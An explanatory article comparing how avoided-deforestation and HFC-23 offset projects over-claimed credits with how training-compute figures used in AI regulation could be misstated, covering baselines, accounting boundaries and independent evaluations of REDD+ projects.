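# Why carbon offset claims were easier to inflate than measurements of AI computing

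## What does an offset credit claim, and what does a compute figure claim?

A carbon offset credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that the seller claims to have kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies, governments and individuals buy these credits to count against their own emissions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use it to decide which AI developers must meet extra safety duties.

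The party that first calculates an offset or compute figure usually has a stake in it. A forest project earns more from more credits, while an AI developer may escape legal duties with a lower compute total. Researchers have found that many forest projects claimed far more than they achieved. Legal compute thresholds date only from 2023 and have little history to judge them by, so a comparison has to begin with what each number is supposed to measure.

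### What a credit stands for

Several parties handle a credit before anyone uses it. A project developer, which may be a company, a charity or a public body, runs the project and calculates its effect. A verifier, an outside auditing firm that the developer often pays, checks the calculation against the rules of a carbon-crediting program. The program then issues the credits. Verra, an American non-profit, runs the largest program in the voluntary market, the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS). A buyer who wants to count a credit against its own emissions "retires" it in a registry, after which nobody may use it again.

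The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) sets quality criteria for credits. Under its *Definitions* (2024), a credit represents one tonne of the difference between emissions in a baseline scenario and emissions with the project, after any adjustment for leakage (emissions that the project shifts elsewhere). The baseline scenario is what is "predicted or assumed to occur" without the incentive of the credits, all other things being equal.

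The counterfactual is what would have happened without the project. The baseline is an estimate of the counterfactual, and the program credits the project against that estimate. When the baseline overstates the damage that would have occurred, the program issues more credits than the real reduction supports, which is called over-crediting.

Forest conservation is the clearest case. Projects that aim to prevent deforestation, usually labelled REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), supply nearly a quarter of the voluntary market, according to *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025). The developer compares actual deforestation on the site with a baseline, which is the deforestation it expected without the project. West and colleagues observe that a more "catastrophic"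 baseline generally entitles the project to more credits.

Buyers also ask whether a project is "additional". The Carbon Offset Guide, an online reference work on credits, defines an additional project as one that would not have occurred without the incentive of credit revenue. Suppose a landowner who has no intention of clearing a remote forest registers it as a conservation project and then leaves it alone, as before. The project and its counterfactual are identical, so the correct number of credits is zero. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) uses the term "free-rider" for an activity that needed no help from the carbon market and collects credits anyway. The Carbon Offset Guide treats additionality as a question about the baseline, although people often discuss the two as separate quality tests. The question is whether the proposed project is the same as its own baseline scenario,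 in which case there is no gap to credit.

Leakage complicates the calculation further. Farmers who can no longer clear land inside a project may clear land next to it, and a fall in timber supply from one forest may lead loggers to cut more in another. Developers deduct an allowance for this, but they have to estimate it against a counterfactual, because some of the clearing outside the project would have happened anyway. Estimates vary widely. West and colleagues cite a review of 75 avoided-deforestation projects in which the deductions averaged 2.6% for displaced activity and 4.4% for market effects, and a separate study of the forest sector that put average leakage at 39.6%.

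A fire can release the stored carbon years after the developer has sold the credits, so Verra keeps a reserve of untradable credits to cover such losses.

### What a compute figure stands for

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters, and each round takes a great deal of arithmetic. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

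*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed over the whole training process. It distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The paper's example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and a thousand of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²³.

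In practice chips do not keep up their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. With these two quantities and the chip's data sheet, anyone can work out a total. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, works through the case of an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

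200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

Developers calculate compute figures from their own records, and no program issues the figures as Verra issues credits. Developers often keep their totals private, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes public reporting of training compute as unusual. Regulators are the main official users of the figures, which they compare with a compute threshold, the level of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois all chose 10²⁶, a level only a handful of models had exceeded by mid-2026,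 according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

The European Commission can demand information from AI developers and, since August 2026, can fine them. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. None of this yet amounts to the routine, figure-by-figure verification that a carbon credit goes through before a program issues it. On paper, offset claims are therefore audited more closely than compute figures, but they were still inflated.

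A compute total is also a modest claim. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend thresholds only as a first filter, followed by closer tests. Even if a developer reported its operations perfectly, regulators could still learn little about how dangerous the model is. That is a fair objection to using the total to judge risk, but it doesn't make the total inaccurate.

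### The two formulas

Leaving leakage aside, and taking losses in hectares, the two calculations look like this:

credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × carbon per hectare

compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Half of the offset formula is about as reliable as the compute formula. Satellites photograph forests, so an analyst who doubts a developer's figure for observed loss can recount the cleared hectares in the images. Carbon per hectare takes more work to check, because someone has to measure trees on sample plots, but it can also be measured. It is given here in tonnes of carbon dioxide, the unit Verra uses for carbon stocks.

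Satellites cannot observe the baseline loss, because it is the loss that would have occurred without the project. Researchers can estimate it better after the fact, but it remains an estimate. One common method uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar areas without a project, to represent the forest as it would have been. West and colleagues regard such after-the-fact methods as more reliable than the forecasts developers make in advance, but they add that results can depend on the analyst's choices and that no single method is definitive.

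Every quantity in the compute formula, by contrast, describes something that happened. The chips sat in a building, drew power and ran for a certain number of days. Outsiders may have no access to the records, and the developer may have kept them badly, but the compute figure has a true value, and the chips' use left traces of it.

### How a small error in the baseline becomes a large one in the credits

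The subtraction in the offset formula matters as much as the missing observation. Take an invented forest of 100,000 hectares that holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The developer sets a baseline loss of 1.0% a year, or 1,000 hectares. Satellites show a loss of 0.4%, or 400 hectares. The project appears to have saved 600 hectares in the year:

(1,000 − 400) × 500 = 300,000 credits

Now suppose the true counterfactual loss was 0.5%, or 500 hectares. The project really saved 100 hectares:

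(500 − 400) × 500 = 50,000 tonnes

The developer overstated the baseline by a factor of two, which made the number of credits six times too high. Five of every six credits represent no emissions reduction, although the satellite data and the carbon figure were both correct.

To see the general pattern, let *B* be the true counterfactual loss, *A* the actual loss with the project, and *k* the factor by which the baseline overstates *B*. The ratio of credits issued to credits earned is

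(*kB* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*)

The carbon per hectare cancels out. With *k* = 2, *B* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.4, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, as before. If the true counterfactual loss *B* was only 0.41%, the same doubling gives 0.42 / 0.01 = 42, and at 0.401% it gives 402. The ratio grows without limit as *B* approaches *A*, because the denominator shrinks towards zero but the numerator does not. When *B* equals *A*, the project saved nothing and the ratio is undefined, yet a doubled baseline of 0.8% would still yield 200,000 credits.

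Rearranging the same expression shows which projects are most affected. If *s* is the share of the threatened loss that the project really prevented, (*B* − *A*) / *B*, the ratio becomes 1 + (*k* − 1) / *s*.

| Share of the true counterfactual loss prevented | Over-crediting if the baseline is 10% too high | Over-crediting if the baseline is twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 times | 2 times |
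| 50% | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 11 times |
| 1% | 11 times | 101 times |

If a project stops deforestation completely, the percentage error in its credits equals the percentage error in its baseline. The less deforestation a project prevents, the larger the percentage error in its credits becomes for the same baseline error. This is a problem in a market, because the weakest projects gain the most, proportionally, from a given exaggeration. The number of credits doesn't show which projects are weak, since an excellent project and a feeble one with a generous baseline can both receive 300,000.

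Subtraction also magnifies errors in the observed loss. If the developer in the example had used the correct baseline of 500 hectares but reported 200 cleared hectares instead of the actual 400, the credits would have tripled, from 50,000 to 150,000. Unlike a baseline error, a second analyst with the same satellite images could catch this mistake. An error in carbon per hectare has a smaller effect because that figure only multiplies the result, so doubling it doubles the credits.

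All the factors in the compute formula behave in this milder way. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and reports a utilisation of 40%, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 20%, the true total was about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A twofold error in one factor produces a twofold error in the total, whatever the size of the run. Errors in several factors do compound, so a developer that doubled both the number of chips and the utilisation would report four times the true total. But each factor has a limit that outsiders can reason about. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and Erben and colleagues put the normal range for training language models at 20% to 60%. A developer cannot have used more chips than it could obtain, or trained for longer than the time available.

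The arithmetic limits how wrong a compute figure is likely to be, but not the consequences of an error. Near a threshold, even a modest error can change which side the figure falls on. For example, if a developer's true total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it reports half of that, the reported figure falls below the European threshold.

### Four ways a number can go wrong

An offset credit or a compute figure can mislead even when its formula has no errors and every instrument works. It helps to separate four kinds of failure, because each needs a different remedy.

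The most familiar problem is *false measurement*, in which the recorded value does not match the physical quantity. For example, an analyst mistakes a plantation for natural forest, or a developer reports 10,000 chips when 20,000 were running. The cause may be fraud or carelessness, but the remedy in both cases is to measure again, preferably by a different method. For compute, an engineer can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and compare it with the total calculated from the chips.

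*Changed behaviour* is harder to spot, because the measurement is accurate. People act differently because of how the result will affect them. A landowner who expects past clearing to set the baseline has a reason to clear more before the project starts. An AI developer may end a training run just short of a threshold. The extra clearing defeats the purpose of the offset rule, but stopping the training run early can be partly what the threshold was meant to achieve. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and therefore less risky, model.

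With a *chosen baseline*, the developer can inflate the result by selecting a favourable comparison, even if it reports every measurement honestly and doesn't change its behaviour. It might forecast from a decade of unusually heavy clearing, or from a neighbouring district with more roads. West and colleagues identify this freedom in modelling as one of the main criticisms of forest baselines. A plain compute total can't be inflated this way because it has no baseline. It becomes vulnerable when AI developers or researchers adjust it for better methods. The adjusted figure, "effective compute", is the amount that an older method would have needed for the same result, and it depends on a counterfactual because usually nobody carries out that older, larger run.

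Compute figures look most vulnerable to the last failure, a *chosen accounting boundary*. An accounting boundary is the rule for which activities belong in a reported total. For a forest, it includes where the line is drawn on the map and whether clearing outside that line counts. For a model, it includes choices such as whether to count synthetic data (training data generated by another model) or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ generating synthetic data for it. The main run alone is below the European threshold, but the two together come to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it, even if both amounts are measured accurately.

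Experts disagree about where to draw this line. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, whereas the European Commission also counts the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues warn that any legal definition will encourage developers to design systems that comply with its wording but avoid its intent. If they are right, compute figures would depend on how developers respond to the definition as well as on where it draws the line.

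Still, a dispute over a boundary is easier to settle than a dispute over a baseline. If the developer in this example discloses both amounts, a regulator can calculate the total under either rule and see how much the choice of rule changes it. But even if a forest developer publishes all its satellite images, assumptions and model code, the regulator will not know how many hectares would have been cleared without the project.

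## How did avoided-deforestation projects overstate their baselines?

Verra approved procedures, called methodologies, for setting a forest project's baseline. Most early avoided-deforestation projects used one of four methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015), and researchers call these projects the first generation of REDD+. All four methodologies had the developer measure past clearing in a comparison area and project it forward, and left important decisions to the developer.

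### How a developer built a baseline

The developer began by choosing a methodology. West, Bomfim and Haya tested how much this choice mattered in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (2024). They calculated seven alternative baselines for each of four registered projects, which had each been certified under a different methodology. The alternatives used all four methodologies and some of the options within them. The table shows the predicted forest loss for each project's first five years.

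| Project | Official baseline (hectares) | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1396, Colombia | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| 1112, Brazil | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| 934, Democratic Republic of Congo | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| 944, Peru | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Over these five years, 25 of the 28 alternatives were below the official baseline. For the Congolese project, the gap between the official baseline and the lowest alternative was 20,524 hectares. According to the project's certification report, the forest's carbon stock was about 877 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, so the choice of baseline made a difference of about 18 million credits before deductions. Some of the gaps in the table come from differences in data, because the researchers used their own forest maps and, in the Congolese case, a different comparison area. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign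 group, funded the work.

Next, the developer chose a reference area in which to measure past clearing. It couldn't use the project site, which had to be fully forested at the start and so had almost no clearing to measure. VM0006 and VM0015 generally required the reference area to be within 10% of the project on characteristics such as slope and elevation. VM0007 allowed 20%, and VM0009 set no numerical limit. The Congolese project, certified under VM0009, used a reference area about 650 kilometres away. West and colleagues note that this area was apparently more heavily populated and closer to major markets than the project site.

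That case was extreme, but other projects showed the same tendency. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) traced the reference areas of 17 projects from the maps in their documents and found that these areas were typically easier to reach than the projects and had less forest at the outset. The researchers used travel time to the nearest town with a healthcare facility as a proxy for access to markets. It averaged 25.5 hours for one Peruvian project, but 13.8 hours for the reference area bordering it. People clear accessible forest first, so a more accessible reference area will usually give a higher rate of loss than the project faces.

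The developer then had to forecast future clearing from past clearing. It could often use a simple historical average or fit a trend line, and VM0007 also allowed a forecast based on population growth. VM0009 required a logistic curve, which rises increasingly fast before it levels off. A developer whose project started on the steep part of the curve could claim that clearing was about to accelerate. For the Peruvian project in the table, the logistic curve gave 21,466 hectares, and the two VM0006 calculations gave 3,518 and 3,742. VM0006 was designed to be more conservative. If the trend was upward, the developer had to use the lower end of the forecast's confidence interval, and the method reduced the projected clearing as forest became scarcer.

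Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer also placed the forecast clearing on a map. Software ranked every patch of forest in the region by its risk of clearing and assigned the losses to the riskiest patches first. Only losses that fell inside the project boundary counted toward the baseline. For the Brazilian project, West and colleagues ran two ranking algorithms from the same software package under VM0007. One put 320 hectares of clearing inside the project and the other put 8,713, a 27-fold difference.

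Developers had to test their maps of predicted deforestation against clearing that had already happened, using a score from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. Early versions of the methodologies VM0007 and VM0015 required a score of at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape, but later versions replaced these minimums with a much lower threshold. In one review of nine projects, all nine baselines passed, although the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%.

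A baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years once the program had accepted it. If deforestation fell during that time because the government began enforcing forest law or cattle prices dropped, the project collected credits for the decline. Many projects also gave a start date well before the year they were certified, which let them claim credits for past years. By the time of certification, a developer could already know how much forest the site had lost in those years.

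### What independent evaluations found

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known independent test of these baselines. It is a preprint of an article that *Science* published that August, and it covers 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. Some projects consist of separate blocks of forest, so the researchers started with 31 sites. They kept 26 and dropped the five for which they couldn't find a good enough comparison.

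For each site, they built a synthetic control from areas elsewhere in the same country. They chose areas whose surroundings had been losing forest at a similar rate before the project, and weighted them so that together they matched the site's history of clearing. They then compared clearing at the site and in its control over the project years. Only six of the 26 sites showed evidence of less clearing than their controls.

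The credit calculation covers the 18 projects that had published enough information about their baselines. Their developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls in place of the official baselines, about 5.5 million of those credits, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. The share would be about 9% if measured against the 62 million credits the projects had issued by November 2021.

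*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published two years later, also used synthetic controls, for 52 projects in 12 countries. It found that 19% of the projects had met their reported emissions targets. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works, reports that the team divided the projects into 66 units, of which 21 had significantly less clearing than expected and 11 had more clearing than their controls. It also reports that up to 228 million credits had been issued by the end of 2022 for the 48 projects with public credit data, and that about 35 million of these probably represented real reductions.

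Thirty-five million is 15.4% of 228 million, but the study's abstract gives 13.2% as the share of "tradable credits" that the evidence supports. The two percentages must be shares of different totals, because 35 million is 13.2% of about 265 million. Neither the abstract nor iDiv's account defines the tradable total, so 13.2% shouldn't be used as the share of issued credits.

Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations covering 44 projects. They compared the evaluators' estimates of avoided deforestation with those in the projects' own monitoring reports, on which the credits were based. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluators estimated (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

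| Evaluation | Projects compared | Supported | Claimed | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 5.5 million credits | 89 million credits forecast | 6.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | about 35 million credits | up to 228 million credits issued | 15.4% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 1 hectare | 10.7 hectares in monitoring reports | 9.3% |

The average project was over-credited by less than the overall ratio of 10.7 suggests. The mean ratio across projects was 4.1, though this excludes eight projects that lost more forest than their controls. Without the nine biggest issuers, the overall ratio falls to about 4. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed less than they achieved.

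Projects could be over-credited and still reduce clearing. Thirty-six of the 44 had less clearing than their controls, although for most the difference was too small or too uncertain to be statistically significant. Such small reductions also made the credits especially sensitive to errors in the baseline.

### How well do the findings hold up?

The 2023 study drew strong objections, which deserve an answer on their merits even though many came from people with ties to the carbon market. In the preprint *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for *Science* to retract or heavily revise the study. Mitchard works at Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one of his co-authors sat on an advisory group for Verra's crediting standard. The evaluators have interests of a different kind, because West and the lead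 author of two other pooled evaluations also co-wrote the Swinfield paper.

Two of Mitchard and colleagues' criticisms of the study concern its arithmetic. They say it should have compared its results with credits issued, not credits forecast, and that it used too low a figure for the carbon saved per hectare. They calculate that correcting both would raise the share of credits the study supports from the published 6.1% to 9.8%, which would still leave more than 90% unsupported.

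They also object to the satellite data, a global map of tree loss called Global Forest Change. Suppose a map detects a share *R*d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *R*f of standing forest as cleared. For two areas of equal size, the rebuttal shows that

measured difference = true difference × (*R*d − *R*f)

Errors of this kind make every project look less effective than it was. The map's creators estimate that in the wet tropics it detects 83% of forest loss and has a false alarm rate of 0.2%, so about 17% of the true difference disappears. Dividing the corrected 9.8% by 0.828 raises the supported share to roughly 12%. A study of drier parts of Africa found a detection rate of only 19% and a false alarm rate of 8%, which would hide 89% of the difference. Mitchard and colleagues suggest that, on this basis, the African projects might have been well over 100% effective, which would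 mean developers had set those baselines too low.

*The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, tests whether missing map data could explain one Tanzanian project's high baseline. It assumes for the sake of argument that the map missed four-fifths of past clearing on the site, which raises the historical rate from 7 hectares a year to 35. The project's baseline is still about twice that higher rate in 2018 and climbs to about 15 times it over five years.

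Swinfield and colleagues tested a broader version of the complaint, that public datasets detect less clearing than developers' own maps. In 36 project areas, a European Union dataset showed more clearing than the developers' maps did, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. The test didn't cover Global Forest Change, the dataset Mitchard criticised, and it was limited to land inside the projects because developers seldom published measurements for their reference areas. But the finding of over-crediting doesn't depend on Global Forest Change, since three of the six pooled evaluations used the European data.

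The objections to the control areas are harder to dismiss. The Congolese project is in dense rainforest, but three of the four control areas the 2023 study used for it were mostly savanna. The fourth was rainforest more than 600 kilometres away. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the control areas contained one. Both the developer and its critics compared this forest with places hundreds of kilometres away.

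Mitchard and colleagues also retested whether the controls had tracked the project sites before the projects began. The original study accepted a control if the gap in clearing was below 0.5% of the project's area, a loose standard for forests that had lost less than 0.5% in total. When the team applied two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Small changes to the method also changed the results. When the team removed a filter that favoured controls with similar clearing around them, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

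Verra, which had issued the credits, raised a related point in its review of the preprint. Because a project has to start out fully forested, clearing in and around it is usually low, so controls with a similar history may face little threat. The developer, however, may have chosen the site because a threat was approaching. The whole dispute depends on whether that threat was real. If a new road or a logging permit was about to open the forest, past clearing would understate the danger, and so would any control chosen on past clearing alone. But a developer facing no real threat can make the same claim, and its baseline will look much the same.

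*Response to West et al. (2023)*, by the forest-carbon company Permian Global, adds that the study never showed its synthetic controls to be more accurate than the developers' methods. That is correct, but nobody can show this directly for a real project, because evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the project either. Researchers have instead tested such methods on simulated landscapes, where they know the true rate of clearing, and Swinfield and colleagues report that the methods were reliable there. According to one of the pooled evaluations, an unmeasured influence would also need an effect several times larger than that of the most important measured influence to undermine the evidence of over-crediting.

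Other evaluators compared thousands of small plots or pixels inside each project with similar ones outside, which avoided relying on a few large, badly matched controls. Mitchard and colleagues suggest this approach as a better alternative. Verra considers one of these studies, by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, "moderately reliable" and points to its finding that projects cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. A project can achieve a cut that large and still claim too many credits. If a forest would have lost 0.4% a year without the project but lost 0.2% with it, a developer using a 1% baseline would claim a saving of 0.8%, four times the true one.

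Several of the six pooled evaluations share data, projects or authors, so they are not fully independent. Their estimates for any single project also call for caution, as the Colombian reversal shows. The evidence for over-crediting across the group is much stronger. Over-crediting appears with different forest maps and different ways of choosing controls, and the corrections that critics have quantified are far too small to remove it, except for the one for dry African forest.

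### Did developers cheat?

Developers may have inflated their baselines on purpose by choosing favourable assumptions, or they may have made honest forecasts that proved too high because conditions changed. Alternatively, the projects that reached the market may have been the ones whose baselines happened to be too high.

Brazil is the best example of how baselines could be overstated through honest error. The Brazilian government sharply reduced deforestation from 2004 to 2012, so baselines based on the high losses before 2004 predicted clearing that never happened. Forecasts can be badly wrong even when the forecaster has no motive to distort them. Swinfield and colleagues cite studies of whole jurisdictions with no project, where later clearing differed from the forecast by as much as 100%.

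Honest mistakes, however, should lead some projects to claim too much and others too little, unless a common shock pushes them all the same way. Only three of the 44 pooled projects claimed too little. West and colleagues looked for a common shock in their six countries and found no national decline in deforestation comparable to Brazil's, but the baselines there were still far too high. Even in Brazil, better forecasts were possible. West and colleagues point to the Suruí project, which combined indigenous people's local knowledge with a properly tested model. Of 12 project baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only Suruí's had a trend that matched its synthetic control. The project later collapsed after illegal miners and ranchers overran the territory.

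More credible options were often available, which is evidence that developers chose inflated baselines deliberately. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, the methodology used to issue credits greatly overestimated avoided deforestation. Another approved methodology or different settings could have produced a more believable figure. On four projects, the VM0006 methodology gave results not significantly different from the independent estimates. Earlier research had also found that projects tended to select methodologies that gave higher estimates.

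Still, a pattern of high baselines doesn't prove that developers intended to inflate them. The Brazilian project in the table above used a baseline of 3,199 hectares when it could have used 8,713. The Peruvian project also passed up a higher alternative, though both official baselines were well above most of the alternatives. Consultants may use a methodology because they know it or because it suits the landscape. To establish motive, an investigator would need internal records showing that the developer compared several baselines and kept the most profitable.

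Self-selection can inflate a market's baselines even if every forecaster is honest. For example, a large group of landowners might each be on course to lose 0.5% of their forest a year. Imperfect but unbiased forecasts give them baselines spread evenly from 0.2% to 0.8%. Those with baselines below 0.5% expect too little income from credits and stay out. The rest register, with an average baseline of 0.65%. If their projects hold the loss to 0.4%, they receive credits for an average of 0.25% of their forest a year but save only 0.1%, so the market issues 2.5 times as many credits as it should.

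Landowners also know things about their land that verifiers don't, such as whether the soil is too poor for cattle. If it is, the owner gives up nothing by promising not to clear the land. Low-risk sites are therefore the cheapest to enrol, and a baseline drawn from an area with more clearing makes them profitable. The 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues mapped were remote, which is consistent with this explanation. But it is equally consistent with developers picking sites for good reasons and then choosing convenient reference areas, since either would pair a remote project with an accessible reference area.

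The researchers tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the overstatement in those 17 projects. The developers' figures implied avoided deforestation of 0.95% a year, compared with 0.18% in the independent estimate. The choice of reference area accounted for about 57% of the gap and the forecasting models for about 78%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers also estimated that the developers' maps detected less clearing in the reference areas, which would have lowered the baselines and offset 37% of the gap. They extrapolated that estimate from the project areas. Without it, the models' share falls to about 40%.

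Even this breakdown separates technical steps better than motives. According to the paper's methods, the clearing rates for reference areas come from the years before the projects, and those for control areas from the years during them. Any general fall in clearing between the two periods would therefore count as a bad choice of reference area. The sample is also small, and most of the individual effects weren't statistically significant.

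Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the one-sided errors. Developers' choices and the self-selection of low-risk sites fit them better, but no published evaluation shows how much each contributed. The remedy depends on the cause, because taking the choice of reference area away from developers stops them from picking a favourable one but doesn't stop the owners of low-risk forests from signing up.

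### What updated baselines repair, and what they don't

Verra has already made part of that change. In November 2023 it released VM0048 to replace the older methodologies. The new method sets baselines from average clearing across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over five or six years, using data and risk maps from independent contractors. This removes the hand-picked reference area and the steep forecast curve. But the baseline is still a forecast, and a jurisdiction can choose to join when it expects clearing to fall anyway. A developer can also still look for sites within the jurisdiction that are safer than the risk map indicates. Wood Central's *REDD+ Credits Oversold 11-Fold, but Four in Five Cut Deforestation*, a 2026 trade-press article, describes the older methods as largely retired but their successors as not yet fully in use.

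Swinfield and colleagues want crediting programs to go further and set the baseline at the end of each crediting period. The program would then compare clearing in the project's forest with clearing in matched forests without a project, and credit the difference. Developers wouldn't necessarily wait longer for their credits, since they already have to measure their own forest before the program issues any. Some methodologies for tree planting and timber management now work this way.

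This mainly fixes the outdated forecast. If a government cracks down on illegal clearing or beef prices fall, losses drop in both the project and the control areas, and the project gets no credit for the shared improvement. A baseline updated after the fact would also earn a project more than the old forecast if it protected its forest while neighbouring forests burned. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* observes that a baseline fitted to clearing from 2002 to 2012 couldn't have anticipated that fire would cause 42% of global tree-cover loss by 2025.

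Matching also corrects for some self-selection. A remote, steep project is compared with remote, steep controls, so it earns few credits when neither loses much forest. But analysts can only match on what they can measure. A project will earn too many credits if the datasets omit poor soil that the landowner knows about, and too few if they omit an approaching logging road.

The controls may also stop being comparable. A government may turn one into a national park, or a project may drive loggers into another, which raises the apparent baseline. West and colleagues warn that someone could even degrade a control area on purpose to make a project look better. Suitable controls may run out over a project lasting decades. Developers also find it harder to plan or borrow without a known baseline. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers spread their purchases over several projects, or that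 programs issue fewer credits than the central estimate supports. Both measures limit the damage from random errors, but spreading purchases does little about errors that skew every project in the same direction.

Updated baselines don't remove the analyst's discretion either. In the Colombian case, the estimate was either 7,000 hectares saved or 2,500 lost, depending on a single filter. A developer who could run the calculation both ways and submit the better result would have much the same freedom as under the old methodologies. To prevent this, an independent analyst would have to do the calculation and choose the filter before seeing how it affected the credits.

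## Does metering a quantity stop people from gaming it?

Forest developers could inflate their baselines because nobody can observe how much forest would have been cleared without their projects. An obvious alternative is to pay for, or regulate, only what an instrument can measure, such as the weight of a gas or the amount of soot in a chimney. Training compute is also a physical total, so the history of metered pollutants offers some evidence on whether such totals are safe from gaming. That history is mixed, as some companies reported false readings and others reported gas they had apparently made to be paid for destroying it.

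### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners, also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which they can burn or let escape. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 at first counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned. The treaty had two crediting schemes, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) for projects in developing countries and Joint Implementation (JI) for projects in countries with their own emissions targets, such as Russia.

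On paper these were excellent offsets. Burning the gas earns nothing apart from the credits, so a plant has no reason to do it unless a regulation or a payment supplies one. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, therefore rate such projects as very likely to be additional. The gas is also easy to meter on its way to the incinerator. Leaving aside small losses, the calculation is

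credits = tonnes of HFC-23 burned × 11,700

This formula's hidden baseline is that, without the credits, the plant would have generated the same amount of waste gas and released all of it. But the amount depends partly on how the operator runs the process, and typically ranges from 1.5% to 4% of HCFC-22 production. Operators normally want a low rate because less waste means more coolant to sell, but the credits reversed that incentive.

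A hypothetical plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 1.5% would generate 150 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn about 1.76 million credits for burning it. At a waste rate of 3%, it would earn 3.51 million. If a credit sells for €10, running the process less efficiently would bring in about €17.5 million more a year. Burning the extra gas costs little by comparison. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, plants could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and CDM credits peaked above €24 in 2008.

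Two Russian chemical sites responded much as this arithmetic predicts. Each made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment, each tonne of which counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Three JI projects covered the four plants on these sites. For 2008 and 2009, two of the projects calculated their credits under a CDM method with safeguards against rewarding extra waste. In June 2011 both projects dropped the safeguards, retroactive to January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste generation for both gases jumped to levels the plants had never reached. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than from higher production. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste generation rose too.

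Kollmuss and her co-authors estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. That is 66% to 79% of the credits for the periods without safeguards, and more than half of the 54 million that the three projects received in total. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* quotes Kollmuss as saying that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Still, the timing is hard to explain any other way, because waste generation rose at all four plants just when extra waste began to pay. The gas was no easier to measure before June 2011 than after it, but the rule about which tonnes earned credits had changed.

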